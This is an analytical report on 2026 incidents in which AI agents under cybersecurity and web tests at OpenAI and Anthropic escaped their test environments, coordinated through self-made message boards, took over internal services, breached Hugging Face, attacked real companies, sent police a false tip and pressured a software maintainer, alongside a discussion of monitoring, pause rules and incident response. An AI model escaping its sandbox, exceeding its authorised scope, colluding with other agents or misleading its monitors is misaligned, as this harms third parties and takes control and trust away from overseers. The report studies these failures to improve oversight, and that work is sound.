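That formula holds only if a stop prevents the damage, and here it might not have. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to new runs that OpenAI launched from 7 July onwards. Ending the June run would have protected Hugging Face only if it had led someone to find out what the agents had been doing and to keep the tests off until the problem was fixed. If a pause had a one in ten chance of doing that, the threshold rises to about 2.4%. That still looks low for agents that had already got out of their environment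 and into the network, but it is high enough that a reasonable person on call could have made the wrong decision.

### From the outage to the restart

Late on 4 July, the agents generated so much activity that Artifactory went down. Staff restoring it the next day noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident. They found an unauthorised account, programs that could run commands, and changed settings, which together showed that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, preserved its storage for investigators and revoked the agents' logins.

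OpenAI had a rebuilt Artifactory running about five and a half hours after opening the incident. Over those two days it also removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the route agents had used to become administrators, and limited the requests agents could make. On 6 July it reported the flaw to JFrog, Artifactory's developer. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

The software repair was quick and competent. Closing the hole and changing the logins would have been a decent response to an outside intruder, but these intruders were OpenAI's own models, and the company started them again. The internal research prototype that later led the attack on Hugging Face had been in training while the message board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI later searched the records of one of the training runs behind the prototype and found that probing of the surrounding systems had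 increased over the run, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. Rebuilding Artifactory, which wiped the message board, did not remove those habits from the model's weights.

The agents reached the internet again shortly after midnight, Greenwich time, on 8 July, no more than about a day after the restart. That afternoon they had a new message board. OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about, but the agents found others that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about.

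Nobody could have listed those flaws on 7 July. But agents had just found and used an unknown flaw in commercial software, which was good evidence that they could find a second one. The safer plan was to assume that they would, and to restart on a small scale with people reading the logs. According to METR, the new experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 joined the new board, so somewhere between 1% and 12% did. If 1 agent in 100 behaves this way, a trial with 300 agents has a 95% chance of including at least one, since

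1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

A real trial would have had to be larger or longer than that, because the agents in a small trial might have found nobody to talk to. An agent can easily join an existing board, but starting one takes more initiative. Somebody would also have had to watch the trial. OpenAI already used software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it acknowledges that the software did not run on these evaluations.

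### The breach, and an alert about something else

Agents started taking data from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, four days after the restart. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board took part. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intruders by itself, before OpenAI knew that its own tests were involved. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

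On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual login-related activity around Artifactory. By then agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems, and the alert was about that activity. Responders had little reason to link it to Hugging Face, and at first nobody did. They began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day and found the connection on 20 July. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, this alert would not have gone off, and the company would probably have heard from Hugging Face instead, whose investigators had already come across the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

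OpenAI's security tools raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, and people investigated all of them. Zack Korman, who runs a security company, therefore makes too strong a claim when he says that the labs "don't monitor what's happening" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*, 2026). But the monitoring never alerted the researchers running the evaluation, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Those researchers were best placed to know what the agents were supposed to be doing.

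### Why nobody stopped the agents in time

OpenAI has not published the staff's reasoning for the advice of 27 June, but the most plausible explanation is that they expected a hacking test to produce hacking. OpenAI's first public statement said the evaluation prompted models to pursue advanced exploitation, with the filters that normally block such activity switched off. Staff could therefore have taken a port sweep during ExploitGym for part of the test, much as the guards at the uranium store, who were used to early work crews, could explain away the noise at the wall.

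The test only partly explains why the warnings were missed. In May, the agents were filling in spreadsheets and looking for protein data, so nobody who saw them break the rules could have attributed it to the test. And by the time the on-call staff gave their advice on 27 June, they had found activity that the test did not call for. In ExploitGym, an agent's task is to break into a particular target. The task doesn't include conferring with other agents or using the company's package store as a way into the network. If the researchers had written a short description of what each evaluation may touch and made it available to whoever was on call, it would have been easier to see that the agents had gone beyond the test.

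OpenAI seems to have handled the July outage as an ordinary software vulnerability rather than a reliability fault, such as an overloaded server. Staff first responded to an outage, but within a day they had opened a security incident, preserved evidence and revoked logins, and a day later they reported the flaw to the software's maker. They investigated how the agents had become administrators and fixed that. They may also have asked why the agents were trying to become administrators and whether they would try again, but this did not delay the restart.

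Part of the reason is that the people in charge lacked information that others in the company had. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the 5 July response did not know about the message board or what the communication between agents meant, although a team had seen it in late May. This explanation has the best direct support because OpenAI admits it against its own interest.

The admission is surprising because the responders on 27 June had also found the board, a week before the outage, and they belonged to the incident response operation that those leaders were responsible for. Knowledge of the board was therefore lost at least twice, between teams in May and within the security response in early July. The second loss could be the result of routine, since staff who close an alert as harmless have no reason to brief their superiors about it, and the next shift has no reason to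 look it up. Google made a similar mistake with Linwei Ding, when an investigator closed his case without looking at the earlier uploads recorded in the company's own logs. A simple remedy is to check all earlier alerts about the same system, including closed ones, whenever a new incident opens. On 5 July, searching for "Artifactory" would have been enough to find the earlier alert.

On 27 June, however, the people who gave the advice already had the important facts, so better communication would not have been enough. They appear to have lacked a rule for when to stop the run. OpenAI says that stopping was "not required", which suggests that the run would continue unless someone argued against it. It is also unclear whom the staff were advising and whether they could have stopped the run themselves. All three alerts came at weekends, when senior people are presumably harder to reach.

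There is only indirect evidence that OpenAI lacked a clear rule for when to escalate or stop a run. OpenAI says it is now defining which kinds of behaviour require escalation and clarifying who may pause or terminate a run, which suggests that neither was clear before. But it already had a response plan for AI safety incidents, which it has not published and which may have contained a trigger that staff overlooked or judged not to apply. OpenAI also notes that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents, which could leave a responder unsure which procedure to follow.

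Employees who spoke to The New York Times pointed to a different cause, the pressure to release models on time. According to the article, which the Indian newspaper DT Next republished as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, two employees emailed top executives months before the breach to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible. The workers said no extra security measures followed. An OpenAI spokesman said the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

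The Times saw the emails, so the warning is well supported. Commercial pressure may explain why the monitoring was thin, and a company in a hurry is also more likely to restart its tests two days after a compromise. But nothing published links the emails to the decisions of 27 June or 7 July, and the model that did most of the damage was never meant for release. Commercial pressure is best treated as background, and as a reason to expect that a responder without a clear rule will let the run continue.

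The evidence supports lost information and a missing rule as the main causes far better than it supports the idea that OpenAI mistook the outage for a technical fault. The expectation that a hacking test looks like hacking probably contributed on 27 June. The missing rule seems to me the more basic of the two main causes, because a rule would also have helped with the lost information.

When a run stops early, researchers ask where their results are, managers ask when the test can restart, and someone has to write down an answer. So if a rule had stopped the first run in which agents reached the forbidden internet, the leaders of the July response would very probably have heard about the message board long before 5 July. OpenAI didn't need to foresee a message board to write such a rule. It had already decided that these agents should have no internet access, and only had to add what would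 happen if they got it and who would carry that out.

### Negligence or hindsight

Outside specialists harshly criticized these decisions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that the company had "missed and failed to act on" several signs. The security advisory firm IANS went further in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). One of its experts, Jake Williams, argued that the security team clearly knew agents were exploiting Artifactory but did not add the monitoring that would have caught them doing it again. He called this "nothing short of negligence". His colleague Jessica Hebenstreit thought the published details made OpenAI look worse, although she appreciated that the company had published them.

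Williams's argument is strongest for the days after 5 July. Watching a system closely after an intruder has taken it over is ordinary practice and doesn't depend on any theory about AI. OpenAI lists only repairs and restrictions for 5 and 6 July. The list may be incomplete, but any extra monitoring failed to detect the new message board or the renewed internet access for more than a week.

OpenAI replies that the signs are clearer in hindsight. Its technical report says that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI concedes more in the post published the same day, where the same sentence has "should have" instead of "could have". The post adds that weaknesses in how the company escalated early signs contributed to the incident.

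Warnings are easier to recognise in hindsight, but how far that excuses OpenAI depends on the date. It is a fair defence of the team that saw something odd in late May, when, according to OpenAI, no group of AI agents was known to have attacked anyone without authorisation. The public also sees that observation first in a list of events that led to a breach, without the other oddities the team saw that month, which led to nothing. OpenAI hasn't published how many alerts its tools raised in June, so outsiders can't tell how much the port sweep stood out.

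The defence is much weaker for 7 July. By then OpenAI had confirmed that agents in its evaluation had used a previously unknown flaw to take over an internal service. Staff could have seen that the same agents might do something similar again, even without predicting an attack on Hugging Face. The harm so far had been an outage and some lost working time, and people tend to take more reassurance from a near miss like that than they should.

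Neither of OpenAI's documents specifies which signals should have led to an earlier response, or what that response should have been. Other labs that run similar tests would need both details to write their own rules for when and how to respond.

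## The response to the Hugging Face breach and the rules written after it

Hugging Face stopped the intruders on its own on 13 July 2026, a week before either company knew that they were OpenAI's agents. By then the agents had been taking secrets from Hugging Face's production servers for more than two days. OpenAI's response began on 19 July and took ten days. The response led to a new procedure under which staff should pause a suspicious run unless they can show within half an hour that the alarm is false.

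### A warning that stayed at low priority

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, dated the detection only to "earlier this week". The company published a much more detailed timeline on 27 July. A summary by the IT firm noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), puts the intruders' last recorded action at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access. OpenAI puts their first theft of secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, almost 58 hours before that last action. About two thirds of the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face later reconstructed took place that weekend.

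Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real security alerts from noise, and says it discovered the breach by linking those signals. But nobody responded to the warning quickly enough. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* concludes from the timeline that the system detected the attack but failed to get the operators' attention. According to noze, the alert's priority stayed too low.

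Many of the signs were weak on their own. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of an industry post-mortem that Hugging Face's team reviewed, writes in an article for the training organisation SANS that the agents' early probing produced many low-confidence events, each below the threshold for calling someone. Together, such signs can still be strong evidence, as the fence alarms at Y-12 were. If one event in 10,000 belongs to a breach and each sign is ten times as common in a breach as in normal traffic, one sign raises the chance of a breach to only about 0.1%, but four independent signs raise it to about 50%.

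Kaspersky points to another overlooked warning sign. Over several days, Hugging Face's defences blocked numerous attempts at one type of attack, and nobody reacted. Security software often logs a blocked attack as informational because the defence worked. But an attacker who fails hundreds of times and keeps trying may well find another way in, so a rising count of blocked attempts is worth calling someone about even if none did any harm.

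Hugging Face said in its notice that a high-severity signal now alerts the on-call responder by phone within minutes, on any day of the week. This is a sensible response to a breach that ran over a weekend, but it will not help if the system again rates a serious alert too low.

A company can plant decoys, such as fake passwords and servers, that no employee has reason to touch. Almost any use of them is hostile, so the alerts they trigger need little rating. Lee recommends using decoys liberally, and OpenAI is adding similar tripwires to its research systems.

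### Clearing the intruders out

Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, removed their footholds, rebuilt the machines they had taken over and replaced the affected credentials. The agents had left pieces of hacking exercises across its systems, and responders couldn't tell these from real malicious software. According to Lee, the responders therefore rebuilt roughly a third of the infrastructure from clean copies. This was a lot of work, but it meant they didn't have to judge every fragment correctly.

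Hugging Face also had to find out what the agents had taken. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company as saying that, while still fighting the intrusion, it retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they had used as a base. That machine belonged to someone else, so a company that wants to be able to do the same should ask its lawyers beforehand whose permission it needs.

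The agents had disguised much of the data they moved. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and Hugging Face found the rest only after working out how the data was disguised. A company that replaced only the secrets found by the simple search would leave the intruders able to use the other three quarters.

### The models that refused to help

One person would need more than seven working weeks to read 17,600 actions at a minute each, so Hugging Face turned to commercial AI models. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models "refused a large part of that work" because the analysis meant submitting large amounts of real attack code, and their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

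There is a good reason for the refusals, since an attacker can also claim to be investigating a breach. But they came when a delay could do the most harm. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face says this let it do in hours what would usually take days, and kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company again.

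Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it. It has a commercial interest in that advice because it hosts open models, but Lee gives the same advice and adds that a procedure for requesting an exception from a vendor is no substitute. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users only after the breach.

An AI lab can presumably run its own models without these restrictions. In a case like this one, though, the model best suited to reading the logs might be the one suspected of causing the breach, or a closely related model. A lab should therefore also have another developer's model ready.

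### How two investigations became one

Hugging Face published its first notice three days after the attack ended. It told users it did not yet know whether the breach had affected customer data or which model was behind the attack. It recommended that they replace their access tokens and said it had informed law enforcement. On 27 July it reported that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, apparently related to the hacking tests. Hugging Face separated what it knew from what it didn't more clearly than RSA or Microsoft had. But its first notice included no technical traces, such as the addresses the attackers had used, that other companies could have looked for in their own logs.

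OpenAI's enquiry as a customer on 17 July did not reveal the connection. On 20 July, while investigating the alert about its research systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with an outside service. It asked Hugging Face to revoke them, but Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this as the moment OpenAI realised it was dealing with the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

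If Hugging Face already had that address on 17 July, the companies could have made the connection three days earlier by comparing traces. Hugging Face had reason to be careful, because it couldn't know whether OpenAI was the source of the attack or another victim. But the delay hurt OpenAI, because on 19 July the agents took control of one of its research clusters.

OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, the day after discovering it. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the notice that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was true of the activity on its own systems, but readers could easily take it to mean that OpenAI had found the Hugging Face breach by itself.

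### Ten days to shut everything down

OpenAI's technical report gives these times for the main steps:

| Date (UTC) | What OpenAI did | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | Received the alert about its research systems | – |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Began stopping the hacking tests | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| 20 July, first hours | Removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 stores they had used for messages | Half a day |
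| 20 July | Blocked the hacking test from running at all and initially cut off outbound network access | About a day |
| By 23 July | Had reports that all work with the research model's family had stopped, and locked down the weights | 4 days |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives | 6 days |
| 29 July | Shut down another saved version from the same family | 10 days |

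The agents did the most harm in the first five and a half hours. In that time they read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI kept passwords and keys, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They also broke out of their container and gained full control of the machine it ran on.

Responders needed some of that time to work out what the alert meant, because it concerned logins and did not obviously point to the tests. They also seem to have had no quick way to stop the tests once they knew. OpenAI is now building a tool that can find and halt evaluations across the company by type, agent or task. If the tool had existed in July, one person could presumably have ended every hacking test within minutes of identifying the cause.

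Shutting down the models took even longer. On 23 July OpenAI had reports that all work with the model family had stopped, but it did not stop training and use of the research model until 25 July. It is unclear what was still running in between. On 28 July OpenAI announced that it had deactivated, encrypted and restricted that model, and a day later it shut down a little-used version from the same family. A lab's list of its weights should include every saved version and what is running it, because the lab cannot shut down a copy it has forgotten about. Investigators would need the same list after a theft of weights.

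### The thirty-minute rule

OpenAI published its new procedure on 26 August. It relies on the software that checks models' written reasoning, which OpenAI had not run on the July tests. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning, the type of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. For the stronger Astra models, the requirement also covers all other work with tools. When the software finds something, the procedure is as follows:

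- The system notifies security and research staff, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes of the software bringing the activity to light.
- The most severe alerts, such as a violation of a critical security boundary, page staff around the clock. Those who receive the page may end the experiment.
- If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

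The rest of the procedure was unfinished in August. OpenAI was developing severity levels for behaviour such as trying to get around a boundary or coordinating with other agents without permission, with a set response for each level. It promised to specify which teams must take part, and to clarify who decides whether to pause a run, isolate systems, notify affected parties or approve a restart. It was also working on software that ends a test if nobody answers the page.

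The duty to pause is the most important change, because it reverses the default. On 27 June the on-call staff advised that stopping was not required, so the run continued. Now a run should stop unless someone can rule out a problem. With the invented figures used earlier for that decision, the rule pays for itself if it averts one such incident in every 400 pauses. On 19 July, a page at 12:03 would have led to a pause by 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the secrets. (That alert came from a different monitoring tool, so the rule would have had to cover it too.)

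The new rule's effect depends on what counts as a false positive. On 27 June the responders established that the alert was genuine and still thought the run could continue. If OpenAI treats an alert as false once someone has explained it, the same people could make the same decision under the new rule. It would be safer to call an alert false only if the reported event didn't happen or someone had authorised it in advance.

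The rule may also be too slow. The two half-hours can run consecutively, and the first begins only when the software detects something. At Hugging Face, agents were sharing stolen credentials on their message board 26 minutes after the first theft. A pause an hour into that attack would have limited the damage but not prevented it, which is a good argument for OpenAI's long-term aim of fully automatic shutdowns in severe cases.

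The procedure binds only OpenAI. Experts at IANS noted that OpenAI's report leaves open which standards, controls and governance structures the industry should adopt.

### Would the new monitoring have caught the July agents?

OpenAI claims that its present monitoring would have paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". A page about any of three earlier events would have come that early. The agents first took secrets from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July. They had regained access to the internet 76 hours before that and set up their new message board 60 hours before. By the morning of 9 July, 44 hours before the breach, they were running commands on a system belonging to a customer of Modal, another company.

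OpenAI doesn't say which event would have triggered the page. If the software had caught the first internet access, the company could have claimed more than three days. Either it chose a cautious figure or it expects the software to miss the earliest signs.

The claim is weaker evidence about future incidents, because OpenAI tested its monitoring on an incident it had already studied, after using what it learned to improve the monitoring's detection of this kind of behaviour. Some guards at Y-12 had a similar advantage when they watched simulations of the mock attacks a day in advance. A good result shows that the software can recognise the July incident now that people know what to look for. A fairer test would use misconduct that the software's developers had never seen.

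OpenAI also gives no rate of false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that it runs 30,000 agents in an ordinary week and the software wrongly pages staff over about 1 in 1,000 of them. Staff would get 30 false pages a week, and each time three teams would have half an hour to prove that nothing is wrong. At about 1 in 100, they would get more than 40 a day and would probably learn to declare false positives very quickly.

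OpenAI says that before the incident it already monitored many of its most advanced training runs in this way. The agents' first notes to each other appeared during training. If those runs were among the monitored ones, either the software missed the notes or people did not act on what it found. OpenAI could clarify whether they were by publishing which runs it monitored in May.

### The incident of 20 September

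The procedure was first tested in public within a month. On Sunday 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent queries to an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, 2026).

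In June, agents that had gained control of an internal service carried on for more than a week. In September, OpenAI stopped a training run over a much less serious incident, in which an agent had contacted a chatbot. Stopping a training run usually costs more than stopping a test, so this suggests that the company has become more willing to stop.

The response is weaker evidence that the 30-minute rule works, because the known sequence of events is dated only by day. To judge the rule, outsiders would need the times of the agent's first outside request, the alert, the page and the stop. The wider pause went beyond the published rule, which covers only the activity that caused the alert, so senior people probably decided on it at the time.

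Restarting training will be a harder test. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. But OpenAI was presumably also confident when it restarted the tests on 7 July, and its agents were back on the internet about a day later. A condition that someone else can check, such as passing a closely watched trial, would be safer.

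No later incident appears to have publicly tested the rule by 7 October. OpenAI shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This was a product decision, made without the time pressure of responding to an alarm.

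### Deciding in advance or at the time

The argument for fixing such decisions in advance is that people choose differently in a planning meeting, where nobody's experiment is at stake and there is time to compare the harm from a pause with the harm from a breach. A fixed rule also protects a junior engineer who stops a senior researcher's run. An auditor can check afterwards whether staff followed a rule, but would find it much harder to check whether they used good judgement.

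Psychologists have tested a personal version of such rules, in which people decide in advance what they will do if a certain situation arises. In *Implementation Intentions and Effective Goal Pursuit*, Gollwitzer and Brandstätter (1997) asked students to write a report on their Christmas Eve within two days. About three quarters of those who had first chosen when and where to write it did so, compared with about a third of the others. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) reviewed 94 tests of such plans in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* and found a medium-to-large effect on goal achievement on average.

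Effects in everyday life can be much smaller. In *Using Implementation Intentions Prompts to Enhance Influenza Vaccination Rates* (2011), Milkman, Beshears and colleagues invited some of a company's employees to write down a date and time for their flu jab. About 37% of them got the jab, compared with 33% of those who weren't prompted.

These plans mostly help people do something they already want to do. They might well help a responder swamped with alerts notice the important one. But the staff on 27 June considered stopping the run and advised against it. The experiments also involved individuals who lost little by following their plans, whereas in a company one group may write the rule and another may bear the losses from a pause. The experiments are therefore better evidence for having a clear trigger than for expecting people to obey it under pressure.

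The best argument for discretion is that a rule can cover only what the people who wrote it imagined. OpenAI's planned triggers include unauthorised coordination between agents, which came as a surprise in the last incident, but OpenAI accepts that future incidents may not resemble that one. An immediate stop can also be a mistake, because a human thief who notices it may destroy evidence or switch to a foothold that nobody has found. A strict rule also gives people a reason to describe events so that it doesn't apply. A manager who knows that a severe alert will halt an experiment may be tempted to call it moderate.

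A good rule can meet the first objection by letting responders stop a run for causes that aren't on the list, while still requiring them to stop when a listed trigger occurs. The risk of alerting a human thief is real, but it is a much better reason to delay when a company suspects theft by an outsider than when it is testing its own agents. Once weights are leaving the network, there is much less reason to delay on those grounds. To guard against relabelling, a lab can have someone outside the research team assign the severity.

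It therefore makes sense to decide the first step in advance if it causes little disruption and is easy to undo, like pausing a test. Decisions such as whether to rebuild a system, whom to accuse and when to restart are better left to people who have had time to look at the evidence.

### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

AI companies can repeal the safety rules they write for themselves. Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

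Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also argued that a single company might not be able to meet some of the requirements for more capable models without industry-wide coordination. RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible supports the second argument.

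The argument from competition is serious, but Anthropic also had competitors when it made the pledge. The pledge had probably become harder to keep. Other people have little reason to rely on a pledge that lapses when it becomes hard to keep, even if the company's reasons for dropping it are sincere.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule should be easier to keep, because pausing one test delays little work and gives a rival no real advantage. A lab that paused all development could fall behind the leaders, so a promise to do that probably needs outside support, such as a law or an agreement between rivals. OpenAI's September pause shows that a lab may make a large sacrifice without either, though OpenAI can end that pause whenever it chooses.

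Even a rule that is easy to follow can lapse without being repealed if staff gradually become quicker to dismiss alerts as false. A lab could guard against this by giving its board or an outside evaluator a record of each time staff were paged, how long the decision took and whether the run stopped.

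## Late discovery and late notice: Anthropic's test records and the Australian Medicare portal

After OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic checked whether its own models had done anything similar. It found three break-ins, the earliest from April. Neither Anthropic nor the first two victims it reached had noticed them. OpenAI was also searching its records, and by 12 August it had found a June break-in at an Australian government website, but it took another four weeks to tell the Australians.

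### 141,006 old test runs

Anthropic regularly tests how well its model Claude can hack. One common test is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to break into a machine on an invented company's network and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic generally keeps transcripts of such runs, including the model's written reasoning. On Thursday 23 July its staff began searching the 141,006 runs in which they thought Claude could have reached the internet, using an AI agent because there were too many to read. They found suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all hacking tests, and by Friday they had identified three incidents.

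Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the three incidents to six runs. In four runs, the invented target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real one, taking credentials and getting into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. In the last run, a research prototype scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company, but stopped on its own when it concluded that the company was real.

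On Monday 27 July Anthropic notified the three organisations and Irregular, the contractor that built the tests. The two victims it could reach had detected nothing. It was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on 30 July. The public site's security system had removed the malicious package, but the removal didn't lead anyone to Anthropic.

Occasional spot checks would probably have missed the break-ins too. If someone had read a random 1% of the runs, more than 1,400 transcripts, the chance of opening at least one of the six would have been 1 − 0.99^6, or about 6%. For a 90% chance, they would have had to read almost a third of all the runs. Software could much more easily flag every run in which a machine outside the test network answers.

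### An internet connection that nobody had checked

Anthropic had told Claude in each test that it had no internet access, but the test machines did have access because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with Irregular, its testing contractor. Neither company knew. In July, Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. In its October filing for a stock market listing, it put more of the blame on the contractor, attributing the open connection to the contractor's error, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

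Other labs used the same contractor, Irregular. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) records that Meta disclosed on 5 August that a similar hack had happened during Irregular's testing. On 18 September, after an enquiry from The Wall Street Journal, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May during Irregular's tests. A mistake at one contractor can affect all its customers at once, even though each lab may have thought of the contractor as an additional safeguard.

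A test machine could try to open an outside web page before each run and cancel the run if the page loads. Anthropic concluded that it would have found the problem sooner if it had carefully checked every route to the internet and monitored the logs in real time. It promised to monitor transcripts continuously, improve its tools for investigating them and vet its contractors more rigorously. It also arranged an independent review by METR.

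Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson of Bloomberg that many in his field would see the mistake as "sloppy", and that an ordinary security company could face lawsuits for it. Jake Williams, who had also criticised OpenAI's handling of its agents, called the breaches at both companies negligence because neither had initially detected them itself. Andrew Morris, whose company GreyNoise works with a frontier lab on security, said models will always cheat to complete a test, so their makers should expect it.

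The criticism is fair for the months before July. Isolating dangerous software is routine in the security industry, and these attacks used basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. The criticism is less fair for the week after OpenAI's announcement, when Anthropic stopped its tests on the first day of the search and wrote to the victims on the fifth day. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, concluded that Anthropic found the hacks because it looked for them, so nobody knows how many others there have been.

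### The incident that the first search missed

Anthropic's own July search had also missed an incident. In August, staff collecting transcripts for METR found a set that the search had overlooked, although the machines in those runs had also had internet access. In one run, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's systems. KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reported the disclosure in September. According to the stock market filing, the model also gained administrator access, changed settings and obtained someone's personal data.

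Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software first flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Anthropic found in its own tests that an AI model checking another can be misled by that model's claims. One of its new monitoring tools, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's repeated claim to be in a simulation. A separate monitor that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

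Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation. It had said that the models attacked real companies because they believed everything was simulated, and that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training. By September it thought the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model mostly continued. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed, and that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis. The September summary also mentions that Opus 4.7 deleted records at the company it attacked, which the July account left out.

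### Milder cases, and a pause to protect the weights

At first Anthropic searched mainly the hacking tests that were supposed to be offline. It later extended the search to tests that use real websites, and on 9 October it published more cases. According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026), models had run commands on outside servers, submitted forms on real websites, got round access restrictions and evaded limits on a web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minor, but cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its safeguards worked.

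On 18 July, during a test in which it had to invent and carry out tasks on random web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip through a web form, claiming to have information about an unsolved murder. The tip ended up in spam and never reached an investigator. Anthropic found the incident only in late September and told the police on 8 October, a delay the police called unacceptable, according to izvestia.kiev.ua's *Під час випробувань ШІ Claude Haiku самовільно подав 20 фейкових заявок*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The same testing produced 20 applications for American visas. Anthropic had forbidden the model to open accounts or buy things but had not properly restricted form submissions.

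On 23 October Anthropic published its review of a test that the UK's AI Security Institute had run in the summer. Mythos 5 had invented identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into accepting malware.

Three days later, Anthropic disclosed in a stock market filing that it had delayed training a new base model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against the theft of weights and other secrets. Investors and the public learned of the delay only afterwards. Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause the previous February, so the delay is evidence that a lab may pause without such a pledge.

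Anthropic itself also suffered an intrusion, according to the Turkish newspaper Sabah's *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026). Sabah reported in late October that Anthropic had confirmed unauthorised access to sales, personnel and IT systems through another company's business software. Anthropic reportedly closed the access the same day and said that nobody had reached its model weights, source code or users' messages. If this single newspaper's account is right, separating the office systems from the weights protected the weights.

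### Eighty-four days from break-in to notice

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicine for an internal test. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. The portal held totals and no patient records.

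Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the aftermath of the break-in using almost 100 pages of messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. The team did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, 84 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after documenting it.

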